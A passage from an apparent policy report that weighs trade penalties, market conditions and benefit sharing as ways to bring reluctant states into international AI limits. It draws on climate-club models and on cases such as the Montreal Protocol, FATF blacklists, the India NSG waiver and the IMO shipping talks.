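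In the club version, a player could choose a treaty that committed them to contribute if at least one other player chose it too, and to fine anyone who didn't contribute. A member lost 1 point for each fine they imposed, and the fined player could fine them back on the same terms.

The club increased cooperation compared with a game without a treaty or fines, but it did not increase the players' total earnings. Fines and retaliation probably offset the gains. Casari and Tavoni describe their design as a stress test because they removed two of the assumptions that favour Nordhaus's club.

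The payoffs they chose also made the large player the hardest to discipline. By refusing to contribute, it kept 12 points and gave up the 8 it would have got back, a saving of 4. The other two players could fine it only 2 points each, so even the maximum fines only cancelled out that saving. A small player saved 8 by refusing and could lose 16. If governments behaved the same way, a club would recruit minor states easily but struggle to recruit the ones that matter most. Governments may do better than students playing for small sums, since ministers have advisers and can negotiate at length before they choose.

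### Trade offers in alliance talks

Evidence from real negotiations is rarer, partly because lists of treaties leave out the talks that failed. Researchers who look only at signed treaties can count how many included trade terms but cannot tell whether those terms made agreement more likely. The political scientist Paul Poast addressed this problem in *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), a study of European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. He collected data on failed negotiations, combined them with an existing database of alliance treaties, and found that offers of trade concessions substantially increased the chance of agreement.

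Governments choose when to make such offers. They might add trade terms when a deal is already close, which would make the offers look more effective than they are, or when talks are in trouble, which would make them look less effective. Poast used matching, which compares negotiations that included an offer with similar ones that did not. This removes the influence of differences he could measure, but not of those he couldn't, such as a foreign minister's private sense of how the talks were going.

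Alliance talks resemble a bargain between leading AI powers in that they usually involve a few governments that can each make or break the deal. But every government in the sample had agreed to negotiate, so the study cannot show whether a trade offer would bring a state to talks that it rejects altogether, as the United States rejects global governance of AI. The study also measures only whether governments reached agreement, not whether they honoured it.

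### Where the results conflict and how AI differs

The studies generally find that linkage can bring in states that would otherwise stay out, and the two club simulations both find that this gets harder as the limit gets stricter. Their findings on penalties differ, largely because they make different assumptions about who the penalties hurt.

| Study | Does excluding outsiders hurt members? | Can outsiders retaliate? | Result |
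|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | No, small tariffs benefit them | No | Most regions join if the limit is modest |
| Farrokhi and Lashkaripour | Members choose the tariffs that suit them best | Yes | All join, at a price that depends on the founders |
| Buchner and colleagues | Yes, they lose joint research | No | Members would rather not exclude the United States |
| Casari and Tavoni | Yes, each fine has a cost | Yes | More cooperation, but no higher earnings |

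Retaliation alone does not make a club fail, since Farrokhi and Lashkaripour allow for it and their club still succeeds. Clubs do worse in the studies where members lose something by punishing outsiders. An AI club that gave up revenue by withholding chips would probably resemble the last two cases, while one that closed its market to outsiders' AI services would probably be closer to the first two.

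The gains from being first in AI could also far exceed these penalties. In Nordhaus's example, the 4 percent tariff costs the United States $15.6 billion a year, or about 0.1 percent of its 2011 output. That is enough to change a decision about a $25 carbon price, but it is unlikely to sway a government that expects the first country with far more capable AI to gain a lasting military advantage. For such a government, accepting a limit would be like accepting a carbon price far above $100, and Nordhaus's club already struggles to attract members at $100.

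The small number of leading AI developers could make limits easier to sustain, but it could also make one refusal more damaging. Barrett and Dannenberg note that trade cooperation is easier to sustain than climate cooperation because it works pair by pair, so a country can answer one partner's tariff without punishing everybody else. A limit between two leading powers could work the same way. But a climate club that covers most emissions prevents most of the damage, whereas an AI club without one of the leaders might prevent very little. In Nordhaus's model, each extra tonne of emissions does the same harm. He notes that a catastrophic threshold, beyond which the damage is unlimited, would change the problem and could make agreements unstable when several countries join or leave together.

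In all the simulations and experiments, members know who has kept the limit. After every round, Casari and Tavoni's players saw who had contributed, and governments can estimate carbon emissions from fuel use. Training runs are easier to hide than emissions, and a developer can make its models more capable by improving its methods without using more chips. If members cannot detect violations, a heavy penalty on outsiders gives a refuser a good reason to join the agreement and then cheat.

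## What happened when real agreements penalised outsiders?

In the simulations, penalties work best when members lose little by imposing them and outsiders lose little by complying. Governments' experience with penalties over ozone, money laundering, nuclear supplies, aviation and shipping mostly fits that pattern. The exception is shipping, where a government threatened penalties to stop an agreement.

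### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The original wording of *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required parties to stop importing these chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect. From 1993, developing-country parties could not export them to non-parties either. The parties also had to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing those products from non-parties too.

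A 1990 amendment extended the export ban to every party. The current version of the treaty, also published by UNEP, applies the import ban to chemicals added by later amendments as well. A state that skipped an amendment therefore became an outsider again for that amendment's chemicals.

The bans cost members little because the protocol could take effect only after ratification by states that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption, so members could mostly trade with one another. Barrett pointed out that the bans also kept production from moving to outsiders. The parties could exempt an outsider that proved it was keeping the limits, so a state could avoid the penalty without joining.

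Every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009. It is hard to tell how much its trade bans contributed, because funding and cheap substitutes became available at about the same time.

China and India at first refused to join, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage. In June 1990 the parties created a fund to cover developing states' costs. They gave it $160 million for three years and promised up to $80 million more if other developing states, mainly China and India, joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. The import ban had applied to both since January 1990, but neither joined until after the fund was created, which suggests that the money mattered more. But both joined before the general export ban began in January 1993, so the prospect of losing supplies may have led them to join sooner.

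South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence of the trade bans' effect. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and electrical goods, joined in February 1992 and did not draw on the fund. Taiwan could not join or receive money from the fund because the UN does not recognise it as a state. It adopted the limits anyway to protect its exports.

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, uses ratification dates to estimate whether each state that joined made others more or less eager to follow. Free-riding should make them less eager, while a trade ban should make them more eager because each new member closes another market to outsiders. Wagner also runs counterfactual simulations to explore why states' decisions affect one another. The dates alone could not separate the effect of the trade bans from that of other inducements, because membership and funding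 grew in the same years that substitutes became cheaper.

Substitutes probably mattered most to the rich states. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it gains of more than $1 trillion even if it acted alone. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs and expected to sell the replacements. The United States hardly needed a penalty to accept the protocol. The bans and the fund were needed to win over states for which the limit was fairly cheap but less obviously worthwhile.

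Trade liberalisation may later have sped up ratification of the protocol's amendments. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) finds an association between the two, but this is weak evidence that trade deals caused the ratifications, because governments that open their economies may also be more willing to join treaties in general.

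### Letting banks impose the penalty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) leaves the punishment to banks. This small intergovernmental body in Paris sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and reviews how well countries apply them, according to a Lawfare review of a book by the political scientist Julia Morse. The standards are not legally binding. The FATF's 16 founding members were rich countries with most of the world's major financial centres, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP).

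The Financial Action Task Force publishes a blacklist of countries whose controls on criminal money have the most serious defects, and a grey list of countries that have promised to fix theirs under supervision. A bank in New York or London risks heavy fines if it handles criminal money, so it may demand more checks on customers from a listed country, or drop them. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) argues that this pressure works when investors trust the body that compiles the list and the listed countries compete for capital.

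Market enforcement is more credible than state A's threat in the two-state example because a bank that drops a risky customer protects itself, and no minister has to give up anything. Much of the harm falls on the listed country, including its honest exporters, who can no longer get trade finance.

Morse argues that the task force's record shows market pressure can lead governments to change policy. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, find the logic plausible but call the evidence that listing drives investors away "mixed at best". They point out that most research on the subject relies on anecdotes.

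Both positions could be partly right. A finance minister who expects investors to flee may rush a law through parliament, and the investors may then stay. In that case, capital flows alone would understate the list's effect. But governments on the grey list have already promised reforms, and some would have carried them out without any pressure from banks. A country can also pass a law in a few months and enforce it badly for years, so a count of new laws can overstate how much money laundering the list prevents.

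The lists have done less against states that are already cut off or too important to cut off. Iran and North Korea have spent years on the blacklist, but sanctions had already driven most foreign banks out of both. The task force suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but put Russia on neither list. In 2016 its reviewers failed the United States on the transparency of company ownership, but the United States was never listed either. An AI body modelled on the task force would probably have the same difficulty with the largest AI powers.

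### India's exemption from nuclear supply rules

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, coordinates exports of nuclear fuel and technology. In 1992 its members agreed to supply a state only if it accepted international inspection of all its nuclear facilities (full-scope safeguards). The rule exempted the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India had never joined that treaty, and it could not open every facility to inspectors without giving up its weapons programme.

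Being shut out hurt India. By 2008 its reactors were running at little more than half capacity, largely for lack of uranium. But India kept its weapons and tested more in 1998. It was in the position of state B when racing on is worth more than any trade deal, and sixteen years of the supply rule did not change that.

The suppliers were losing sales, and the United States also came to want India as a partner against a rising China. In 2005 the two governments agreed to seek civil nuclear trade, and India later promised to open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspectors while keeping the rest for military purposes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that members adopted an exemption for India by consensus on 6 September 2008, after discussing an American draft. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, accused the United States of using "strong-arm pressure" on six governments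 that had openly opposed the exemption.

India accepted some obligations in return, though not the original condition. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reports that the exemption incorporated a statement by India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, reaffirming the country's commitment to disarmament and non-proliferation. The exemption did not directly mention future nuclear tests. Members had to tell one another what they supplied to India, but each could decide for itself how to respond if India tested again.

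Indian prime minister Manmohan Singh welcomed the end of a "technology denial regime" in his *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008). Kimball (2008), of the Arms Control Association, called the group's decision a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" and described India as a holdout.

But India had long objected to the NPT on principle, because the treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. It was not holding out for better terms, and it did not join in 2008. The suppliers gave it most of the benefits of membership anyway, which damaged their own rule more than rewarding a holdout for joining would have. Imported fuel for India's civil reactors also left more of its own uranium available for weapons.

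Supporters could answer that the old rule had failed and that inspecting 14 reactors was better than inspecting hardly any. No state left the NPT in the following decade, despite fears of an exodus. The damage to the suppliers' bargaining position is easier to see. Pakistan asked for similar treatment, and China later sold it reactors, claiming that an agreement made before China joined the group covered them. A supplier that tells the next outsider to accept full inspections now has to explain why India didn't have to.

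### The EU's charge on foreign airlines

From January 2012 the EU required airlines to hold emission permits for every flight into or out of its airports, covering the whole journey, so a flight from Beijing to Paris needed permits even for the part over Siberia. Airlines that refused could be fined and eventually banned from European airports. The EU offered to exempt incoming flights from countries that adopted equivalent measures, which made the charge a conditional commitment as well as a penalty.

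The charge was small, because the EU gave airlines about 85 percent of the permits free. China, India, Russia and the United States opposed it anyway, mainly because the EU was regulating flights outside its own airspace without their consent. The EU's highest court upheld the charge in December 2011, but China still told its airlines not to comply, and Airbus complained that Beijing was holding up orders worth more than $10 billion. The US Congress moved to let the government forbid American airlines from taking part.

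In November 2012 the EU announced that it would suspend the charge on flights to and from other continents for a year. The charge would return unless the UN's aviation agency made progress on a global scheme. Governments agreed in 2013 to design one and adopted it in October 2016. Under this scheme, airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere to offset growth in their international emissions above a baseline. The EU had wanted a cap on total emissions. The scheme made participation voluntary until 2027, and China and India stayed out of the voluntary phases. The EU repeatedly extended its suspension.

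The charge probably brought the global scheme forward. The Kyoto Protocol had assigned aviation emissions to the UN agency in 1997, and fifteen years of talks had produced little before the EU set a deadline. But the outsiders had learned that they could make the EU retreat, so they had little reason to accept a strict scheme. Airlines flying within Europe kept paying because no foreign power objected on their behalf.

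Such objections have continued since the dispute ended. C2ES's *Considerations For the First Climate and Trade Dialogue* (2026) records that some governments regard climate-related trade measures as coercive and unfair to poorer countries, while others consider them necessary to prevent leakage. A government that feels coerced may spend more resisting a charge than it would have spent paying it.

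### American threats against the shipping agreement

The United States used linkage in the opposite direction in 2025. Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, had drafted a Net-Zero Framework that would make large ships pay for some of their greenhouse gas emissions. According to *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026), the framework would set two fuel standards that tighten every year. A ship that missed the stricter standard would pay a fixed fee on the shortfall into a common fund, and a ship that missed both would pay more. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries with their costs.

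In April 2025 the United States walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against any country that supported the framework, but 63 delegations endorsed it anyway. The threats became more specific before the vote on adoption in October. The Standard's *US threatens to sanction nations that back shipping carbon tax* (2025) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio and two cabinet colleagues promising to fight by "imposing costs on countries". According to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework at the UN*, the costs could include tariffs, port fees, visa restrictions for ships' crews and sanctions on individual foreign officials. *The Trump Administration Must Reject This Globalist Scam* (2025), from the office of Rep. Buchanan, a Republican, went further and urged the administration to use every trade negotiation then under way as leverage.

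On 17 October the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. If five of the 57 had voted the other way, the motion would have failed 52 to 54. Postponing the framework needed only a simple majority, rather than the two-thirds required to adopt it, so the United States did not have to persuade most of the framework's supporters.

The timing of the threats and the loss of momentum since April suggest that the threats mattered, but other pressures also worked against adoption. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Liberia among the opponents, and the oil producers had their own reasons to object. Greece, Cyprus and Malta threatened to break with the rest of the EU. States with more than half of the world's registered shipping tonnage can also overturn an adopted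 measure by objecting in writing, so a narrow vote to adopt might not have lasted.

Still, a hypothetical example shows why such threats can work on a government that wants the agreement. Suppose one supporter values the framework at 20 units and thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that its vote will decide the result. Voting for the framework is then worth 1 unit. If it also sees a 1 in 4 chance that the United States will punish it for that vote, with a loss of 8 units, it can expect to lose 2 units on average. It is better off voting for delay, even though it would prefer the framework to pass. Free-riding now works against the agreement, because each supporter hopes that others will take the risk. A pact to compensate or defend any state that the United States punished could change this calculation, but accounts of the talks describe no such pact.

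In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to abandon the Net-Zero Framework altogether, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). At the session that ended on 1 May, members kept the framework as the central negotiating text but left alternatives under consideration. Schuler's *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (2026) reports that the State Department credited a coalition including Saudi Arabia, Liberia, Panama and Argentina with forcing members to consider those alternatives. In a statement that MarineLink published, Laura DiBella, chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, pointed to the commission's power to monitor states whose shipping rules disadvantage American trade.

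Support for the framework's basic design appears to have held. After talks in September, observers quoted in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) estimated that at least two-thirds of states favoured a central system of charges and rewards. That should have been about enough to adopt the framework, but the members never voted, and on 4 December they postponed the decision again. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports that two weeks of meetings had produced a three-page outline and no legal text. It also cites a Financial Times report that DiBella had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that backed the framework.

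Talks resume in April 2027. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) expects no charge before 2029 and gives 2030 as the first possible compliance year. The United States, the largest exporter of liquefied natural gas, has proposed a voluntary reward scheme that would count the gas as an eligible fuel. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries for the deadlock and warns that the others may weaken the rules to reach consensus.

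The United States has obtained at least two delays without having to carry out its threats against states that vote for adoption. Tariffs on dozens of countries would also have hurt American importers, possibly more than the framework itself, which Zaritsky and Patrick estimate would cost each American about $15 a year by 2030. The framework's supporters never tested whether the United States would accept the cost of imposing those tariffs.

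### Which conditions made a difference

| Case | What outsiders or opponents stood to lose | Cost to those imposing the penalty | What the targets did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in ozone-depleting chemicals and some products | Small, and the bans protected members' industries | All eventually joined |
| Financial Action Task Force | Easy access to foreign banks | Small for most banks | Many states changed their laws; Iran and North Korea stayed on the blacklist |
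| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Reactors and fuel | Lost sales and strained relations with India | India kept its weapons and won an exemption |
| EU aviation charge | Access to European airports without paying for emissions | Threatened aircraft orders and a trade dispute | Refused, retaliated and later agreed to a weaker global scheme |
| US threats over shipping | American market access, port access and visas | Untested | Enough governments voted for delay |

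In the first two cases, it helped that states could replace CFCs or rewrite banking laws without giving up anything they considered vital. India, by contrast, would have had to give up its nuclear weapons. A government that sees advanced AI as a military necessity would probably behave more like India than like South Korea. The EU's airline charge cost foreign governments little, but that was not enough to win their compliance because the charge greatly offended them.

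The EU struggled because its targets could retaliate. China could threaten Airbus, while few states on the grey list could threaten the banks of New York and London. Retaliation also works best against a single government or company. The Montreal Protocol's members shared the cost of their bans, and the task force's pressure comes from thousands of banks that no single foreign government can punish.

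A penalty also lasts only as long as the most powerful member wants it. The United States decided that India was worth more as a partner than as a warning to others, and persuaded the other suppliers to exempt it from their rule. Each supplier had a veto because the group decided by consensus, but none was willing to use it against the United States.

Blocking an agreement seems easier than enforcing one. At the IMO, the United States needed a few governments to hesitate on one afternoon in October 2025, and the others to keep preferring consensus to a vote after that. A club that wants to restrain an outsider has to keep up its penalty for years and check that the outsider complies. The American success is therefore poor evidence that similar threats could force a reluctant state to accept a limit and keep to it.

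Five cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, because there are almost as many conditions as cases and several occur together. The Montreal Protocol had cheap substitutes, generous funding, broad membership and low-cost penalties, so we can't tell whether it would have failed if one of them had been missing. The cases are also well known partly because their results were dramatic. A threat that a government considered and quietly dropped would not be as well documented.

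Different cases might have given different answers. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) examined five other security arrangements, including the international bodies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons. They found that both bodies attract states by supporting peaceful uses of the technology, which is more like the Montreal Protocol's fund than its trade bans. But the Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-parties and has 193 members, so it might well have counted as another success for penalties.

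American power is a simpler explanation for all five results. The United States supported the Montreal Protocol and the task force, sought India's exemption, opposed the airline charge and threatened supporters of the shipping framework, and each time it got most of what it wanted. So no penalty in these cases made the United States accept a limit it opposed. The Kyoto Protocol took effect without the United States, but its members imposed no comparable penalty on the country. China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, but at that time its economy was smaller than Canada's and other states were offering to pay.

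## Which linked commitments have been proposed for AI?

Researchers who design AI agreements have borrowed heavily from the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping and combat money laundering. Most of their designs are clubs whose members trade AI products or chips only with states that accept the rules. The designs differ in how much they demand and in whether they need the United States and China to join from the start.

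### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out one of the most detailed trade-based designs. It proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify the countries that meet them. The organization would check whether a government has written the standards into law and can enforce them. Each government would still regulate its own developers, partly so that foreign officials don't learn the leading laboratories' secrets.

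Under one proposal, governments would license any frontier model trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a computation. They would also license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and companies that do large amounts of training. Data centres would have to deny unlicensed developers computing power. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to models that a state builds for its armed forces.

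Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country chips. The import ban could reach far beyond AI services, for example to cars designed with a model from an uncertified country. That would hurt outsiders much more than a charge on AI services alone, but a customs officer cannot tell from a car which model helped to design it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and point to techniques for marking digital products and tracing their origin.

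They also suggest requiring every certified country to impose the trade bans itself. This addresses the problem that a state usually harms itself when it punishes an outsider. Suppose a club has ten members, and each member's trade is worth 1 unit with each of the other nine and 2 units with an outsider. Normally each member would rather keep trading with the outsider and let the others shut it out. Under this rule, a member that kept trading would lose its own certification, and the others would have to stop trading with it, so it would give up 9 units to keep 2.

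The rule breaks down if the outsider's market is large enough. If trade with the outsider were worth 12 units, a member would be better off leaving the club, and each departure would make membership less valuable to the rest. Trager and colleagues concede that the exit of a few key markets could set off such a cascade. Their rule would therefore work better against a small outsider than against the United States or China.

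Besides access to members' markets, the organisation would offer practical help. A small state could ask it to monitor local companies, which would be cheaper than building its own regulator. The organisation or a separate body would also share safe AI technology. The proposal argues that the restrictions are compatible with trade law on their face, because the rules allow exceptions for safety and essential security as long as a measure is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism.

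The most serious difficulty is that the great powers disagree more about AI than they did about aviation or nuclear power. A rival might use the organisation to learn what another country's laboratories can do, or fight for control of its board. Trager and colleagues would reserve board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. They would also let a smaller group of states start without the rest. This group could agree faster and might push others towards a broader deal. But it would have less legitimacy and, if its markets were small, little leverage from withholding access to them.

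They are encouraged by the Financial Action Task Force. By 2022, 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012. But they admit that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure.

### A standards body without foreign inspectors

In December 2026, Trager (2026) proposed a simpler version in *Foreign Affairs*. He sees little hope, for now, that the United States and China will agree on a binding treaty about the pace of AI development. But he thinks governments could create a standards body within months, because leaders could found it with a declaration. The G7 created the task force on money laundering that way in 1989, in a short paragraph of a summit statement. A declaration would avoid the wait for ratifications that has held up the Council of Europe's convention.

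Members would adopt common standards and write them into their own regulations. They might ban the deployment of models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require companies to accept outside monitoring and safety tests. They might also allow AI to develop the next generation of AI only under strict supervision and with a way to halt the work. The body would certify countries that met the standards and flag those that did not.

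Flagging a country would trigger trade restrictions. Members could refuse AI products whose supply chains include it, and refuse to sell it chips, cloud computing or the most capable models. Trager cites the Dutch machines that print circuits onto chips, German optics, South Korean memory, and chipmaking materials from Japan and Taiwan. Those suppliers could in principle pressure both the United States and China. He expects both countries to join, especially if their trading partners do, and suggests that members could also reward compliance.

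The body could read American laws and executive orders to find out whether the United States requires developers to report incidents. It would get further information from companies that supply computing power and from agreements under which leading developers share data directly. Because no foreign inspector would enter a company, this arrangement should appeal to governments that would accept a limit but object to outside inspection.

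But a published law doesn't prove that a government enforces it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* favours inspectors who work beside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. That would make an unapproved training run much harder to hide. Trager accepts that the body he proposes would leave gaps, but sees it as a foundation for stronger measures.

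Under his approach, the standards body looks more useful for testing and incident reporting than for a cap on training, which is the kind of limit that states have most reason to evade. Outsiders have a fair chance of noticing if a company sells a model to the public without the required tests, but they are much less likely to notice a secret training run.

### A pause that depends on a model's risk

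Scholefield and colleagues propose a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" in which a model's risk, not another government's conduct, would trigger a pause. States would require audits of every model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and of its developer's security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits.

If auditors found that a French model was too dangerous, the conditional treaty would require France to pause it even if the United States and China were training larger ones. Under a linked commitment, France might promise to pause only if the other two paused comparable models. This would address France's fear of being left behind, but the dangerous model might not be paused. A treaty could combine both commitments, for example by requiring each member to pause its riskiest models and letting it resume if a named rival refused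 to do the same.

The audits would not cover a non-member's models, so the treaty would need to offer a separate incentive to join, such as trade or a share of AI's benefits.

A government reluctant to stop a valuable project could also reasonably challenge the trigger, because tests of AI models are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model is probably safe in one respect if it does badly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, but a model that does well may not be able to help a novice make a weapon.

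Righetti proposes designing tests around the evidence that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. The policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers show that their models are safe. This requirement would stop uncertain test results from delaying a pause, but it would also make the treaty stricter, so states that already dislike the limit would need a larger reward for joining.

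Governments would also have to agree on which models to audit. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their first thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. A threshold near the bottom of that range would affect many more developers than the handful affected by one near the top, and it would give more states a reason to refuse.

### Denying chips to outsiders

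The strictest design makes membership a condition of owning large numbers of AI chips. It comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They fear that superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction.

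Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded that threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval. Members would also restrict research that could produce superintelligence, because better methods let developers do more with the same computation.

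Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. By the draft's estimate, 16 of these chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that speed, they would need about 100 weeks to reach the threshold of 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to go unmonitored could not reach it quickly.

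The draft would allow only parties to own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Parties would deny outsiders both the chips and the equipment for making them, even if those outsiders had no prohibited project. If an outsider worked towards superintelligence, parties could impose sanctions and then escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. Every party would have to assist reasonable measures of this kind, or at least not impede them. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so parties would not have to prove intent.

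In return, parties would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. The draft makes exceptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, some of which could use more computation than the general ban allows.

A state that stays out could object that two other powers are imposing a limit on it without its consent, and that foreign governments might act against projects on its territory. It would have stronger grounds to object to sabotage of its data centre than to a refusal to sell it chips. Joining would not fully answer the objection, since American or Chinese inspectors could veto a member's medium-sized training runs.

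Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so a limit that applies only to willing states would fail. They compare the danger from superintelligence built outside the agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange. They point out that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it.

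This is an argument from self-defence, and its strength depends on how great the danger is. A government that expects superintelligence to cause extinction may think that consent matters little, but one that considers the risk remote will see two great powers reserving a valuable technology for states that accept their terms.

Allowing inspections without membership may partly solve the problem. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. Members of an AI treaty could offer the same terms to any outsider, which could then keep its chips by accepting inspections without signing the treaty. This would resemble the Montreal Protocol's exemption for outsiders that proved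 they were complying with its limits.

An outsider might also obtain chips elsewhere. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* points out that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei that the controls were meant to block. The draft agreement is less vulnerable to this because China would be a party to it and would help enforce the ban.

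Chinese and American membership is also the draft's main political weakness. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They plausibly argue that a coalition led by the two could bring in or suppress almost everyone else. But they admit neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which might help the two powers trust each other but would not give either a new reason to want a halt.

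### Making the middle powers' market conditional on testing

Other designs begin without the United States and China. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argued in Project Syndicate in October 2026 that middle powers should act together, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Under their proposal, countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would make access to their combined market conditional on agreed safety requirements, including mandatory testing before release and independent audits.

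The obligation would fall on companies, and a company that failed to meet it would lose access to the market. Unlike with country certification, its home country would not have to join, so an American developer could qualify even if its government rejected the scheme. Besides keeping its customers, a developer might benefit from dealing with one set of requirements instead of several.

LaForge and Orr also propose that the governments pool money for safety research, share testing facilities and set up common systems for reporting incidents. They want middle powers to bring a joint agenda to the Geneva summit in June 2027, and hope this will encourage the United States and China to adopt stronger safeguards. By October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call for an international AI agency, up from 22 at its launch.

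In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Leicht considers such attempts to gain leverage over AI development unrealistic. He would rather see safety advocates in middle powers work on making AI use go well at home. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he points out that middle powers depend on American chips and models and fear losing them.

That dependence could weaken the threat. In an invented example, a developer earns 10 units in the joint market and would spend 3 on tests and audits, so it should comply. But if the members would lose 15 units without its models, it might threaten to leave and wait for them to back down. They could resist more easily if a rival that passed the tests sold a model nearly as good.

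There is also a reasonable case for the proposal. Leicht himself acknowledges that the market puts strong pressure on developers and that building wholly separate AI products for it is difficult. A developer that sells much the same model everywhere would probably test it once for everyone, so customers outside the joint market would benefit too. The requirement is also easier to accept than a ban on training because it demands less. However, it would not stop a company from using an untested model internally or supplying it to its own country's armed forces.

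On the discussion forum LessWrong, eva b proposed a more ambitious commitment, a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent superintelligence that would not at first rely on the superpowers' cooperation. In eva b's view, these countries cannot compete in the race and may otherwise have to ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after winning. Such an alliance would not protect them if the winner lost control of its AI. But American and Chinese developers would have to give up far more to stop superintelligence than to accept a test before release, so the middle powers would need a correspondingly larger threat or reward.

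### Sharing the benefits of AI

Outsiders might also join in return for a share of what AI produces. "Chips for Peace", a framework published by the legal site Lawfare, would combine this incentive with penalties. The United States and its allies would make three connected commitments: to regulate their own frontier AI, to share the benefits of safe systems widely, and to prevent non-members from undercutting the first two. States that did not comply could lose access to chips and cloud computing.

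The framework would direct the benefits especially to states that would not otherwise receive them. That is fair, but if poor countries receive the benefits whether or not they accept limits, the offer gives them no reason to accept. If members withhold the benefits from countries that refuse, ordinary people there may miss out on better medicine or education because of their government's decision. Members could give everyone some basic services and reserve the more valuable ones for states that join.

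Benefit-sharing should work best on countries without leading developers. Such a country loses almost nothing by accepting a cap on very large training runs. If it loses 0.1 units from the cap and gains 1 from access to a shared model, it is 0.9 units better off by joining. A leading AI power might lose 6 units from the cap, and would gain almost nothing from access to a model like the ones it already has. An offer that brings in dozens of small states could therefore fail to persuade the two most important ones.

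Recruiting small states would still be worthwhile. Developers would have fewer places to move their training to escape the limit, and members could close a larger market to any state or firm that refused it.

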